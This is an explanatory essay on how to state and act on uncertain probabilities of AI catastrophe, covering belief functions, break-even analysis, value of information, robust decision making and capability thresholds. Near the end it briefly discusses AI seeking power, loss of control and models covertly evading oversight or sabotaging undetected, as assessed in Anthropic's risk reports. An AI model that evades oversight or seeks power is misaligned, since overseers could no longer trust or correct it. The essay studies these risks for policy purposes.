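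Someone betting on a single use should accept the same odds for either machine. But if an inspector finds a type of screw on machine B that is four times as common at the dangerous factory, the estimate for B rises from 10% to 16%. No such discovery would change the estimate for A.

The machines also differ over repeated use. The chance of at least one explosion in ten uses is 65% for A but only 45% for B, because B may well be unable to explode. If Hubinger's 10% for the next decade also held for each of the nine decades after it, the risk over the century would likewise be 65% if the 10% were firm, and 45% if it stood for an even chance of 0% or 20% in every decade.

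### Three kinds of confidence

Intelligence agencies try to show how firm their judgments are by labeling them "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser think these labels mix up three different things, and in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017) they propose that analysts report each one separately.

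*Reliability of the evidence* is how much a judgment depends on facts about the case rather than the analyst's earlier assumptions. An analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because careful polling supports it, or because the analyst knows nothing about the race.

The *range of reasonable opinion* is how widely informed people could differ. Before the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that Osama bin Laden was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%.

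*Responsiveness to new information* is how far the estimate is likely to move if analysts keep working with the time and money they have. It matters most to someone deciding whether to wait. Barack Obama first asked for more intelligence on the compound, and approved the raid once the agencies had run out of ways to get it. In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that a site in Syria belonged to a nuclear weapons programme, but they couldn't find the rest of the programme, so they reported low confidence. George W. Bush decided not to attack, partly because the reactor was years from producing weapons material and analysts could keep studying it.

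Little reliable evidence supports Hubinger's 10%, and reasonable opinions about the figure vary very widely. How much new evidence would shift it is harder to judge, because Hubinger didn't say what would change it. A forecaster who also says how far one reassuring event would lower the estimate gives listeners much more useful information.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether the distinctions matter to officials. They gave 223 national security professionals three hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, and randomly varied the probability and the three kinds of confidence. Each kind of confidence affected at least two of the four opinions they asked about. The officials were most inclined to delay when analysts said that further study could change the estimate. Even when analysts said it probably would not, officials were more inclined to wait if the analysts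 disagreed with each other (5.0 on a seven-point scale) than if they agreed (4.3).

That last result is a warning for AI policy, because an official who waits for experts on AI risk to agree may wait indefinitely.

### Ranges and risk curves

The simplest way to show doubt about a probability is to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%, rather than at 40%. Statisticians call this approach *imprecise probability* and describe it with a lower and an upper probability, which can be read as betting prices. Someone with a lower probability of 25% and an upper one of 50% would pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the event happens, would sell one for 50 cents or more, and would not trade at prices in between.

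*Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of statistical methods, argues that a single probability can't capture both chance and ignorance. For example, the 10% for machine B depends on assuming that the two factories are equally likely. Someone with no idea which factory is more likely can say only that the chance is between 0% and 20%.

The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell set out a ladder of ways to treat uncertainty, from crude to detailed, in *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996). Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply it to AI:

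| Level | What the analyst reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard exists |
| 1 | The worst case |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound on the damage |
| 3 | A single best estimate |
| 4 | One risk curve, giving the chance that damage exceeds each possible amount |
| 5 | A family of risk curves, showing how far experts or other sources differ |

For example, an analyst at level 4 might report a 10% chance that AI-assisted crime costs at least $50 billion next year, and a 1% chance that it costs at least $500 billion. At level 5, readers would also learn that the 1% was the average of one expert's 0.1% and another's 1.9%. A level 4 curve combines chance and ignorance, so it does not show whether the experts agreed.

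Touzet and colleagues recommend the higher levels for high-stakes decisions about AI, but warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise. The cybercrime models by Murray and colleagues partly reach those levels, because they show the whole spread of opinion about average yearly harm.

Human extinction involves only one amount of damage, so the level 4 curve shrinks to a single point and adds nothing to a p(doom). Level 5 then means showing several estimates side by side. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% roughly does this with one person's estimates under different assumptions.

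### The defence of a single credence

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that when people choose between actions, a range of probabilities always implies a point estimate, even if nobody states it. The regulator from the previous section, whose threshold for delaying an AI model was 2%, can act on a range of 3% to 10% or 0.1% to 1%, because each is entirely on one side of the threshold. With a range of 1% to 10%, either choice means treating the probability as above or below 2%.

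A fixed rule for using the range doesn't help much. If regulators always act on the top of the range, anyone who wants a restriction can get it by raising the top. If they always act on the bottom, an AI company can avoid one by lowering the bottom. Using the middle turns the range back into a point estimate.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also report that most decision theorists think it is a mistake to treat a known 10% and an ambiguous 10% differently when only the expected result matters. On this view, a forecaster should say 10% and separately describe how far the figure might move. This discloses the uncertainty and still gives the listener a number to act on.

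This answer works well for someone placing a bet, and probably for an official dividing up a budget, but it is less complete when a government has to justify coercion. Friedman and Zeckhauser themselves point out that jurors shouldn't convict a defendant without concrete evidence, even if guilt seems very likely. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same objection to banning open AI models based on a hunch.

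A range that doesn't settle a choice can also be useful, because it shows the regulator that the evidence doesn't settle it either. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the related point that decision-makers who aren't told how strong the evidence is have to guess, and may guess wrong. A range also has an advantage over a point estimate accompanied by an honest account of its quality, because in practice people repeat the number and drop the account.

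### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes the most developed proposal for replacing p(doom) in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

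Lohn begins with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three questions about the next roll then have different answers:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? One side in six certainly has one, so the *Belief* in a star is 1/6, or 17%.
- How far does the evidence leave a star open? Only two sides certainly lack one, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6, or 67%.
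- How likely is a star? One of the three visible sides has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3, or 33%.

Belief and Plausibility come from a mathematical theory called Dempster–Shafer theory. Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the support for catastrophe, N is the support for no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, which is everything the counter-evidence doesn't rule out. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

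In ordinary probability, an 80% chance of guilt means a 20% chance of innocence, but this needn't hold in Lohn's scheme. If a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses a suspect, the Belief in the suspect's guilt is 80%. The other 20% isn't evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have accused the right person, so the triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2].

The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. A forecaster who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with strong evidence that catastrophe probably won't happen and no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with hardly any evidence either way. Catastrophe has a Plausibility of 25% in the first triplet and 99.7% in the second.

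Lohn also shows that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250, as in the 2023 exercise with 22 participants, could share the same Belief. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. Lohn doesn't think this happened, since the worried group cited reasons to expect catastrophe and the sceptics cited reasons not to, but nobody had asked either group the questions needed to check.

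### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% confident of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. Lohn's calculation depends first on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 represent ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Catastrophe then goes unsupported only if both experts fail to provide evidence for it, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The combined Belief is therefore 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, higher than either expert's figure. Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has offered any reason to think that catastrophe won't happen.

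If the remainder is counter-evidence, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert supports catastrophe and the other no catastrophe. With *Dempster's rule*, the analyst discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. With *Yager's rule*, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

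An analyst who considers each expert only 30% reliable can also move the other 70% of each triplet to ignorance. If both experts have merely read the same articles, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling.

| Meaning of the remainder | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Counter-evidence | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
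| Counter-evidence | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Counter-evidence, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Counter-evidence, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Counter-evidence, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Every row starts from the same two statements, 15% and 20%. The results depend on what the experts meant by the remainder, how reliable they are, and which rule suits their disagreement. The method therefore still relies on poorly known inputs, and there are more of them than before. A court may have some record of how often a witness tells the truth, but nobody has a track record on extinction.

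The choices matter even more for a large panel. If ten independent experts each say 15%, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 80% when the remaining 85% is treated as ignorance, and about 1 in 34 million when it is treated as counter-evidence. Real experts on AI risk aren't independent, so neither figure would be right, but an analyst could reach either by applying a published rule.

The 4.2% from Dempster's rule also depends on an unstated assumption about the experts' starting probabilities. Bayes' rule would give the same figure if both experts had begun at even odds and each had found separate evidence against catastrophe. If they had instead begun at 1%, their estimates of 15% and 20% would both reflect evidence for catastrophe, and combining that evidence would give 81%.

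### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by leaving out ignorance, using the formula p = C / (C + N). For the die, this gives the correct 1/3. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it gives 25%, which depends entirely on the 0.4% of the triplet that isn't ignorance. If the support for catastrophe rose from 0.001 to 0.003, the probability would double to 50%, though no expert could tell those two inputs apart.

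Another method splits the ignorance evenly between the outcomes. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recounts that the statistician Philippe Smets proposed basing decisions on the resulting figure, called the *pignistic* probability. For the same triplet, it is 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. A government that would act at a probability of 30% or more would therefore do nothing under Lohn's formula but act under Smets's. The result of an even split also depends on how many outcomes there are, which was the problem with Alexander's 50% for a person who knows nothing.

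Using Belief and Plausibility directly is no easier. With this triplet, the regulator whose threshold is 2% would release the AI model based on Belief (0.1%) but delay it based on Plausibility (99.7%). Lohn thinks very high Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy. But Plausibility is high for any danger nobody has studied, and is 100% even for an invented one with no evidence for or against it, so it can't be used to rank poorly understood risks.

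Lohn concedes that different rules can produce "strange and varied outcomes", that all such figures are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that policymakers should be as sceptical of Belief and Plausibility as of probabilities. Analysts may even be less accurate with the new terms, because they have had more practice with probabilities. Lohn's main claim is that the new terms would help people think and talk about risk, whether or not they measure it better.

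### Pearl's objections

The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised a more basic problem in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that someone could prove it faulty.

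In one of Pearl's examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right, so he has a 50% chance of winning. But his Belief in winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Mary tells him the filling, his Belief rises to 50%, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief would therefore pay to learn the filling, even though the chance of winning is 50% either way.

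Pearl also disputes that the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3, and the jailer names prisoner 2 as innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule instead gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, so the gap disappears even though nobody has learned how the jailer chooses. Ordinary probability bounds keep the full range, but Pearl admits that in practice they are often too broad to be informative.

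Lohn calls Pearl a frequent critic of belief functions, but quotes Pearl's remark that they "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the next sentence, Pearl says that the available methods for combining evidence can't make use of this richness. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, a reply to Pearl, accepts the argument under its stated assumptions but questions whether those assumptions are always necessary.

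Pearl does see one natural use for Belief. Someone who says "I think so, but I'm only 20% sure" usually wants the listener to take the idea *more* seriously, and Belief captures this better than a 20% probability does. Pearl would use belief functions to record what such a person means, then convert the result to ordinary probabilities before anyone acts on it. This supports asking Lohn's two extra questions more than it supports the arithmetic that follows them. An official who asks Hubinger for the evidence both for and against catastrophe will learn something, even if nobody assigns the answers a number.

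### Outcomes nobody has listed

Intervals and triplets describe doubt about outcomes already named. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that researchers contest the structure of AI catastrophe scenarios as well as the numbers in them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, go further and argue that nobody has imagined many of the harms AI could cause. They divide events into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those known only to God. Analysts who work only from observed events make the mistake that the risk theorist Nassim Taleb calls the *Lucretius problem*, which is to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record.

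A p(doom) avoids part of the problem, because "extinction" and "no extinction" cover every possibility. A person can say 10% and include routes to extinction that nobody has thought of. The difficulty arises when an analyst adds up scenarios to get the figure. The analyst can reserve some probability for "something else", as Carlsmith did, but has to guess how much.

Carpenter and colleagues propose to shrink the unlisted part. One team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. The teams then publish the results and repeat the process. The US government already runs something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over Atlanta, an attack that has never happened.

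In their mathematical model, an analyst who doesn't speculate underestimates the total risk. For example, if the imagined scenarios have an expected loss of $10 billion a year, and the analyst would have thought of scenarios accounting for only 40% of that loss unprompted, the analyst's figure is $6 billion too low. But this result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. The Atlanta exercise is also mainly about losses. Insurers know what buildings cost but have no comparable basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

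Separating the writers from the underwriters is the most useful part of the proposal. A vivid story makes an event seem more likely, and people who didn't write the story are freer to call it far-fetched. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process can inflate the risk estimate enough to trigger an unjustified ban.

They also warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may feel that they have imagined nearly all of them, and so underestimate the risk from unimagined scenarios more than someone who never tried to list any.

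## Whether a poorly known probability can still settle a decision

Someone deciding whether to act against a risk often needs to know only whether its probability is above or below the threshold at which the decision changes. The regulator in the earlier example, who could delay an AI model at a cost of $1 billion, only had to judge whether the chance of an accident was above 2%. If a measure is cheap and effective, the threshold can be so low that people with very different estimates of the risk should still agree on the measure.

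### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of a protective measure, and r the fraction of the risk that the measure removes. Without the measure, the expected loss is p·L. With it, the expected total is C + (1 − r)·p·L. The measure is therefore worth its cost if

p > C / (r·L)

If the loss L is set at 100, the cost C is a percentage of what a catastrophe would destroy. A measure that costs 4 and halves the risk is worthwhile if the probability p is above 4 / (0.5 × 100), or 8%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% should oppose the measure and someone who puts the risk at 25% should support it, so they have to settle their disagreement about the risk before they can agree on the measure.

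If the measure costs 0.1, the break-even point falls to 0.2%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the worried group in the 2023 exercise began with 25% for a slightly broader event. Both groups should support the measure, although their estimates differ by a factor of more than 60. The sceptics in the 2023 exercise, who ended at 0.12%, should oppose it at this cost but support it if it cost half as much.

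People who are unsure of a probability should base the decision on the mean of their estimates, as with the bridge that might be rotten. How widely those estimates range matters only if they can learn more before deciding.

The weak point of the rule is r. Few people who publish a p(doom) say how much any particular measure would reduce it, and r is often known no better than p. An error in r matters just as much:

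| Cost of the measure (L = 100) | Break-even p if it removes half the risk | Break-even p if it removes a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 2% |

If the cheap measure removes only a twentieth of the risk, the superforecasters and the worried group disagree again about whether to adopt it. If a measure makes catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, r is negative and no value of p can justify it. Two people who agree about the risk can therefore still disagree about a measure because they estimate r differently.

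### When the loss is enormous

As L grows, the break-even probability falls towards zero. Suppose an official values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, so extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk is then worthwhile if p is above 1 in 40 million. When asked for odds, members of the public put extinction from any cause at 1 in 30 million, which is still above that threshold.

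This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is worthwhile however unlikely it is that God exists, because the possible reward is infinite. The same reasoning supports almost any project whose backers claim a tiny effect on human survival. When the claimed effect is 1 in 40 million, nobody can tell whether a project lowers the risk by that much or raises it. Ord and colleagues made a similar argument about the dropped pencil, saying that without a plausible mechanism, the tiny chances on either side cancel out.

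So a large L can't make up for ignorance about r. The argument is much stronger for a measure with a known mechanism and a break-even point of 0.2%, since people routinely buy insurance against events that unlikely.

The harm from a pause can also be counted in lives, which raises the break-even probability of extinction. In the extreme case, AI would one day prevent every death, and a one-year pause would postpone that day by a year. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If the pause halved the risk of extinction, it would be worthwhile if that risk were above 1.5%. If it removed only a twentieth of the risk, the threshold would be 15%. Both thresholds are within the range of expert opinion, so rough estimates won't settle whether to pause. Someone who also counts the loss of all future generations would accept a pause at far lower probabilities, and forecasts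 can't resolve that disagreement about values.

### The value of finding out first

An official who can postpone the decision can also learn more about the risk first. The *value of information* is how much learning more is expected to improve the decision's outcome.

If L is still 100, r is 0.5 and C is 4, and the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the average risk is 10%. That is above the break-even point of 8%, so an official who has to decide now should act. The expected total loss is 9 with the measure (4 for the measure itself and 5 for the remaining risk) and 10 without it.

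Suppose the official can find out which it is before deciding. If the risk is 0%, the official does nothing, at no cost. If it is 20%, the official acts, at a cost of 4 plus a remaining expected loss of 10, for a total of 14. The average of 0 and 14 is 7, so finding out is worth 2. If the risk is instead a firm 10%, further study is worth nothing, but an estimate given only as "10%" could describe either situation.

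Great uncertainty doesn't by itself make research valuable. If the risk is either 10% or 30%, the official should act in both cases, so learning which is true wouldn't change the decision. The same is true of the measure that costs 0.1 when the risk is either 1% or 20%. An input can therefore account for most of the variance in a risk estimate and still not be worth studying for the decision at hand. Refining the estimate is useful for that decision only if plausible values fall on both sides of the break-even point, so it makes sense to work out that point first.

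Real research also gives imperfect answers. Suppose a test tells the official whether the risk is 0% or 20%, and is right 80% of the time. A result of 20% raises the estimate from 10% to 16%, and a result of 0% lowers it to 4%. The official acts only after a result of 20%, and the average cost is 8, so the test is worth 1. A test that is right 60% of the time moves the estimate only to 12% or 8%. The official has no reason to change course after either result, so that test is worth nothing.

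Waiting may make the measure less effective. If it would remove only 30% of the risk by the time the answer arrived, an official who learned the exact truth would still lose 9 on average, the same as by acting at once. Whether "we need more research" is a good reason to wait therefore depends partly on how fast AI is developing.

### Questions that would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find the future events that would tell people most about AI risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events that would change this estimate substantially and that they considered at least 10% likely, in some cases on the assumption that an earlier event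 had happened. (An interview produces a branching diagram of such events, hence the name.)

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if that event did or didn't happen.

The score for a question depends on both answers. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%, and an event with a 10% chance of happening would raise this to 5% if it happened and lower it to about 0.56% if it didn't. The average change is 0.8 percentage points. Another event would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so a question about it is much less informative on average, with an average change of 0.1 points.

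McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

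These were some of the scores, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's assets, votes or freedom of movement, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that has sought power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Success of an effort to align superhuman AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
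| AI matches human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |

Popular questions did badly partly because people choose questions they find interesting. Nearly half of the platform questions were about faster AI progress, and only 7% were about harm caused by AI, compared with 20% of the questions from the interviews. A forecaster who already expects powerful AI learns little about the risk of extinction from its arrival.

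But the best question scored only 6.34%, and its answer may not come until 2050. Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar result in 2023, when their best crux was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the worried and sceptical groups. There may be no single event in the next few years that would settle the dispute.

The study also had only eight raters. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the raters made difficult conditional forecasts very quickly, and that all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical about AI risk while all the experts were worried. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts gave more weight to whether researchers had managed to align AI, so a government that wanted to persuade both groups would need to track both harm and alignment.

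These scores also differ from the value of information in the previous example because they measure changes in belief, not in decisions. News that lowered someone's estimate from 25% to 15% would score well, but 15% is still above both measures' break-even points of 8% and 0.2%, so that person would still support both. News that raised a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 0.3% might score badly yet lead the sceptic to support the cheap measure. An official considering a particular measure should rank questions by how likely the answer is to move an estimate across that measure's break-even point.

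### Looking for options that work in most cases

Experts may disagree too much for an official to settle on an average probability. Analysts face *deep uncertainty* when they can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the values at stake. In the early 2000s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, developed a method for these cases called *robust decision making*. Analysts run many plausible models instead of choosing the best one, look for options that do tolerably well in most of them, and then identify the conditions in which those options fail.

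For a small example, suppose the risk could be 0.1%, 2%, 10% or 25%, and nobody will say how likely each value is. One measure costs 0.1 and removes a fifth of the risk. Another costs 4 and removes half. With L at 100, the expected totals are:

| Risk | Do nothing | Cheap measure | Expensive measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.18 | 4.05 |
| 2% | 2 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 25% | 25 | 20.1 | 16.5 |

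An option counts as tolerable in a given case if it comes within 1 of the best option in that row. The cheap measure is the robust choice because it is tolerable in three of the four cases, while each alternative is tolerable in two. The analyst can also say that the cheap measure fails above a risk of 13%, where the expensive measure is better. The official can then watch for signs that the risk is above 13%, even though nobody has said how likely that is.

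In a real analysis, a computer would also vary r, the costs and the model's structure across thousands of cases, and search for the combinations in which a policy fails.

But the count depends on which cases the analyst chose to include. If a colleague adds risks of 50% and 90%, the expensive measure is tolerable in four of six cases and the cheap one in only three. Counting cases without assigning them probabilities gives every case equal weight, so people who disagree about how likely a high risk is will instead disagree about how many high-risk cases belong in the table. Someone who thinks Yampolskiy's 99.99% is absurd, for example, won't accept a table with several cases like it.

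Mengesha, Collins and colleagues apply the approach to governments preparing for an AI emergency in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). They criticise governments for ranking threats by likelihood and preparing for the top ones. Pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as happened with COVID-19.

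The researchers describe 28 scenarios covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. To avoid picking only the scenarios they found most vivid, they chose three yes-or-no features for each class and looked for a scenario for each combination. For loss of control, one feature is whether AI has been improving itself. They then ask which abilities a government would need in each scenario, whether it could improvise them in time, and whether anything else could take their place.

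This makes it possible to compare different attitudes to risk. One government might want abilities that help in most scenarios and never backfire, while another might prepare only for the worst cases. In the pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start on those before anyone agreed on p(doom). The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that would stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use ranked first with 32%.

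The ranking deserves little weight, as Mengesha and colleagues say. They assessed only 13 of 65 abilities and rated each one themselves, at most twice. It is also unsurprising that coordination helps in most emergencies. The more interesting result is that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance, and that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. If that held up, a government with half of these abilities might be hardly better off than one with none, and taking a series of small, cheap steps would be a worse strategy than it looks.

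When planners work from a set of scenarios, their choice of scenarios implicitly weights the risks. American emergency planners once used 15 national scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the resulting list of abilities was also weighted towards terrorism. Planning from scenarios also doesn't determine how much to spend or when. A finance ministry choosing between AI preparations and flood defences will still want to know roughly how likely each disaster is.

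Sometimes a rough number is enough to settle a decision. The United Kingdom's national security risk assessment leaves out dangers with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the 2023 sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 64,000. AI therefore meets the likelihood threshold even on the sceptics' figure. However, a separate rule excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and it may keep AI out whichever estimate is used.

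*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces how an initial failure could spread, which barriers might stop it, and why recovery might fail, but deliberately gives no probability of extinction. An engineer can use such an analysis to find a missing safeguard, and blocking an essential step makes that route less likely whatever its probability was. But there are many possible safeguards, and without some idea of p and r nobody can say which are worth their cost.

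### Thresholds for capability and thresholds for risk

AI companies have mostly avoided stating probabilities by tying their rules to what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set *capability thresholds*. When a model reaches one, for instance by becoming able to seriously help with a biological weapon, the company has to strengthen security or limit who can use the model. A *risk threshold* would instead limit the probability and severity of harm, for example to a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a pandemic.

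Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain the preference for capability thresholds by noting that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses. A company can test a model, but it can't observe the chance of a pandemic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that modeling every possible route to harm is extremely hard.

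Koessler and colleagues also note that a company can use a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. Suppose the limit is the 1 in 10,000 just mentioned, and experts judge that a model able to guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic by 1 in 1,000, while a model able only to answer textbook questions would raise it by 1 in 100,000. The company should then start requiring extra safeguards at a capability level somewhere between those two. Both estimates could be several times too high or too low without changing that conclusion.

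A company that sets a capability threshold without such a calculation is still judging probability, because it treats the risk from any model below the threshold as acceptable. Outsiders can't see what level of risk that is. Governments have used the amount of computation that went into training, which is easy to count but even less direct, since it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

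The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find that the EU has never set out how to calculate or combine the two. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks the method that puts its product in a less regulated class. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks but may give their estimates in words.

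A company that sets a capability threshold plans to learn first and act later. It carries on until a test shows danger, and then adds safeguards. This plan has the same weaknesses as waiting for research in the numerical example. It may be of little use if the test is unreliable, and the safeguards may come too late if they take a long time to build. Mengesha and colleagues add that companies' published thresholds differ substantially, that outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and that Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do.

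Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models could dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to the company's private data. If evaluators with that much information can't be sure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such thresholds have lost part of their advantage over risk thresholds.

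### What "low" means

Anthropic also publishes overall judgments of risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Less than a year later, Evan Hubinger, one of the report's two internal reviewers, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The two statements are compatible, because the report is about the models of 2025 and Hubinger's estimate is about future ones. Only his estimate can be compared with a break-even point, because the report doesn't give a number.

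The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" by August 2026. Readers can tell that the company thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or risen a hundredfold.

The reasoning behind the rating is structured like a calculation. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic divides the main part of the risk into three kinds of misalignment: the known kind, an unknown kind that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and an unknown kind that appears only in certain situations. It treats the risk from each as a product of three factors, roughly how likely that kind is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the harm is to go unstopped. It rates most of these factors "low", "somewhat low" or "very low".

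Multiplying probabilities given as verbal ratings increases the uncertainty. If "low" can mean anything from 1% to 20%, the product of two "low" probabilities can be anything from 0.01% to 4%. A government with a break-even point of 0.2% couldn't tell from this whether to act. Verbal ratings are therefore least useful for deciding on cheap measures, where a rough number could be enough to decide.

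The factors also share a source of error. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Many of the report's later claims depend on this one, because they rely on the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. If the first claim is wrong, several factors are too low at once, and the errors don't cancel. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the limitations of its assessment.

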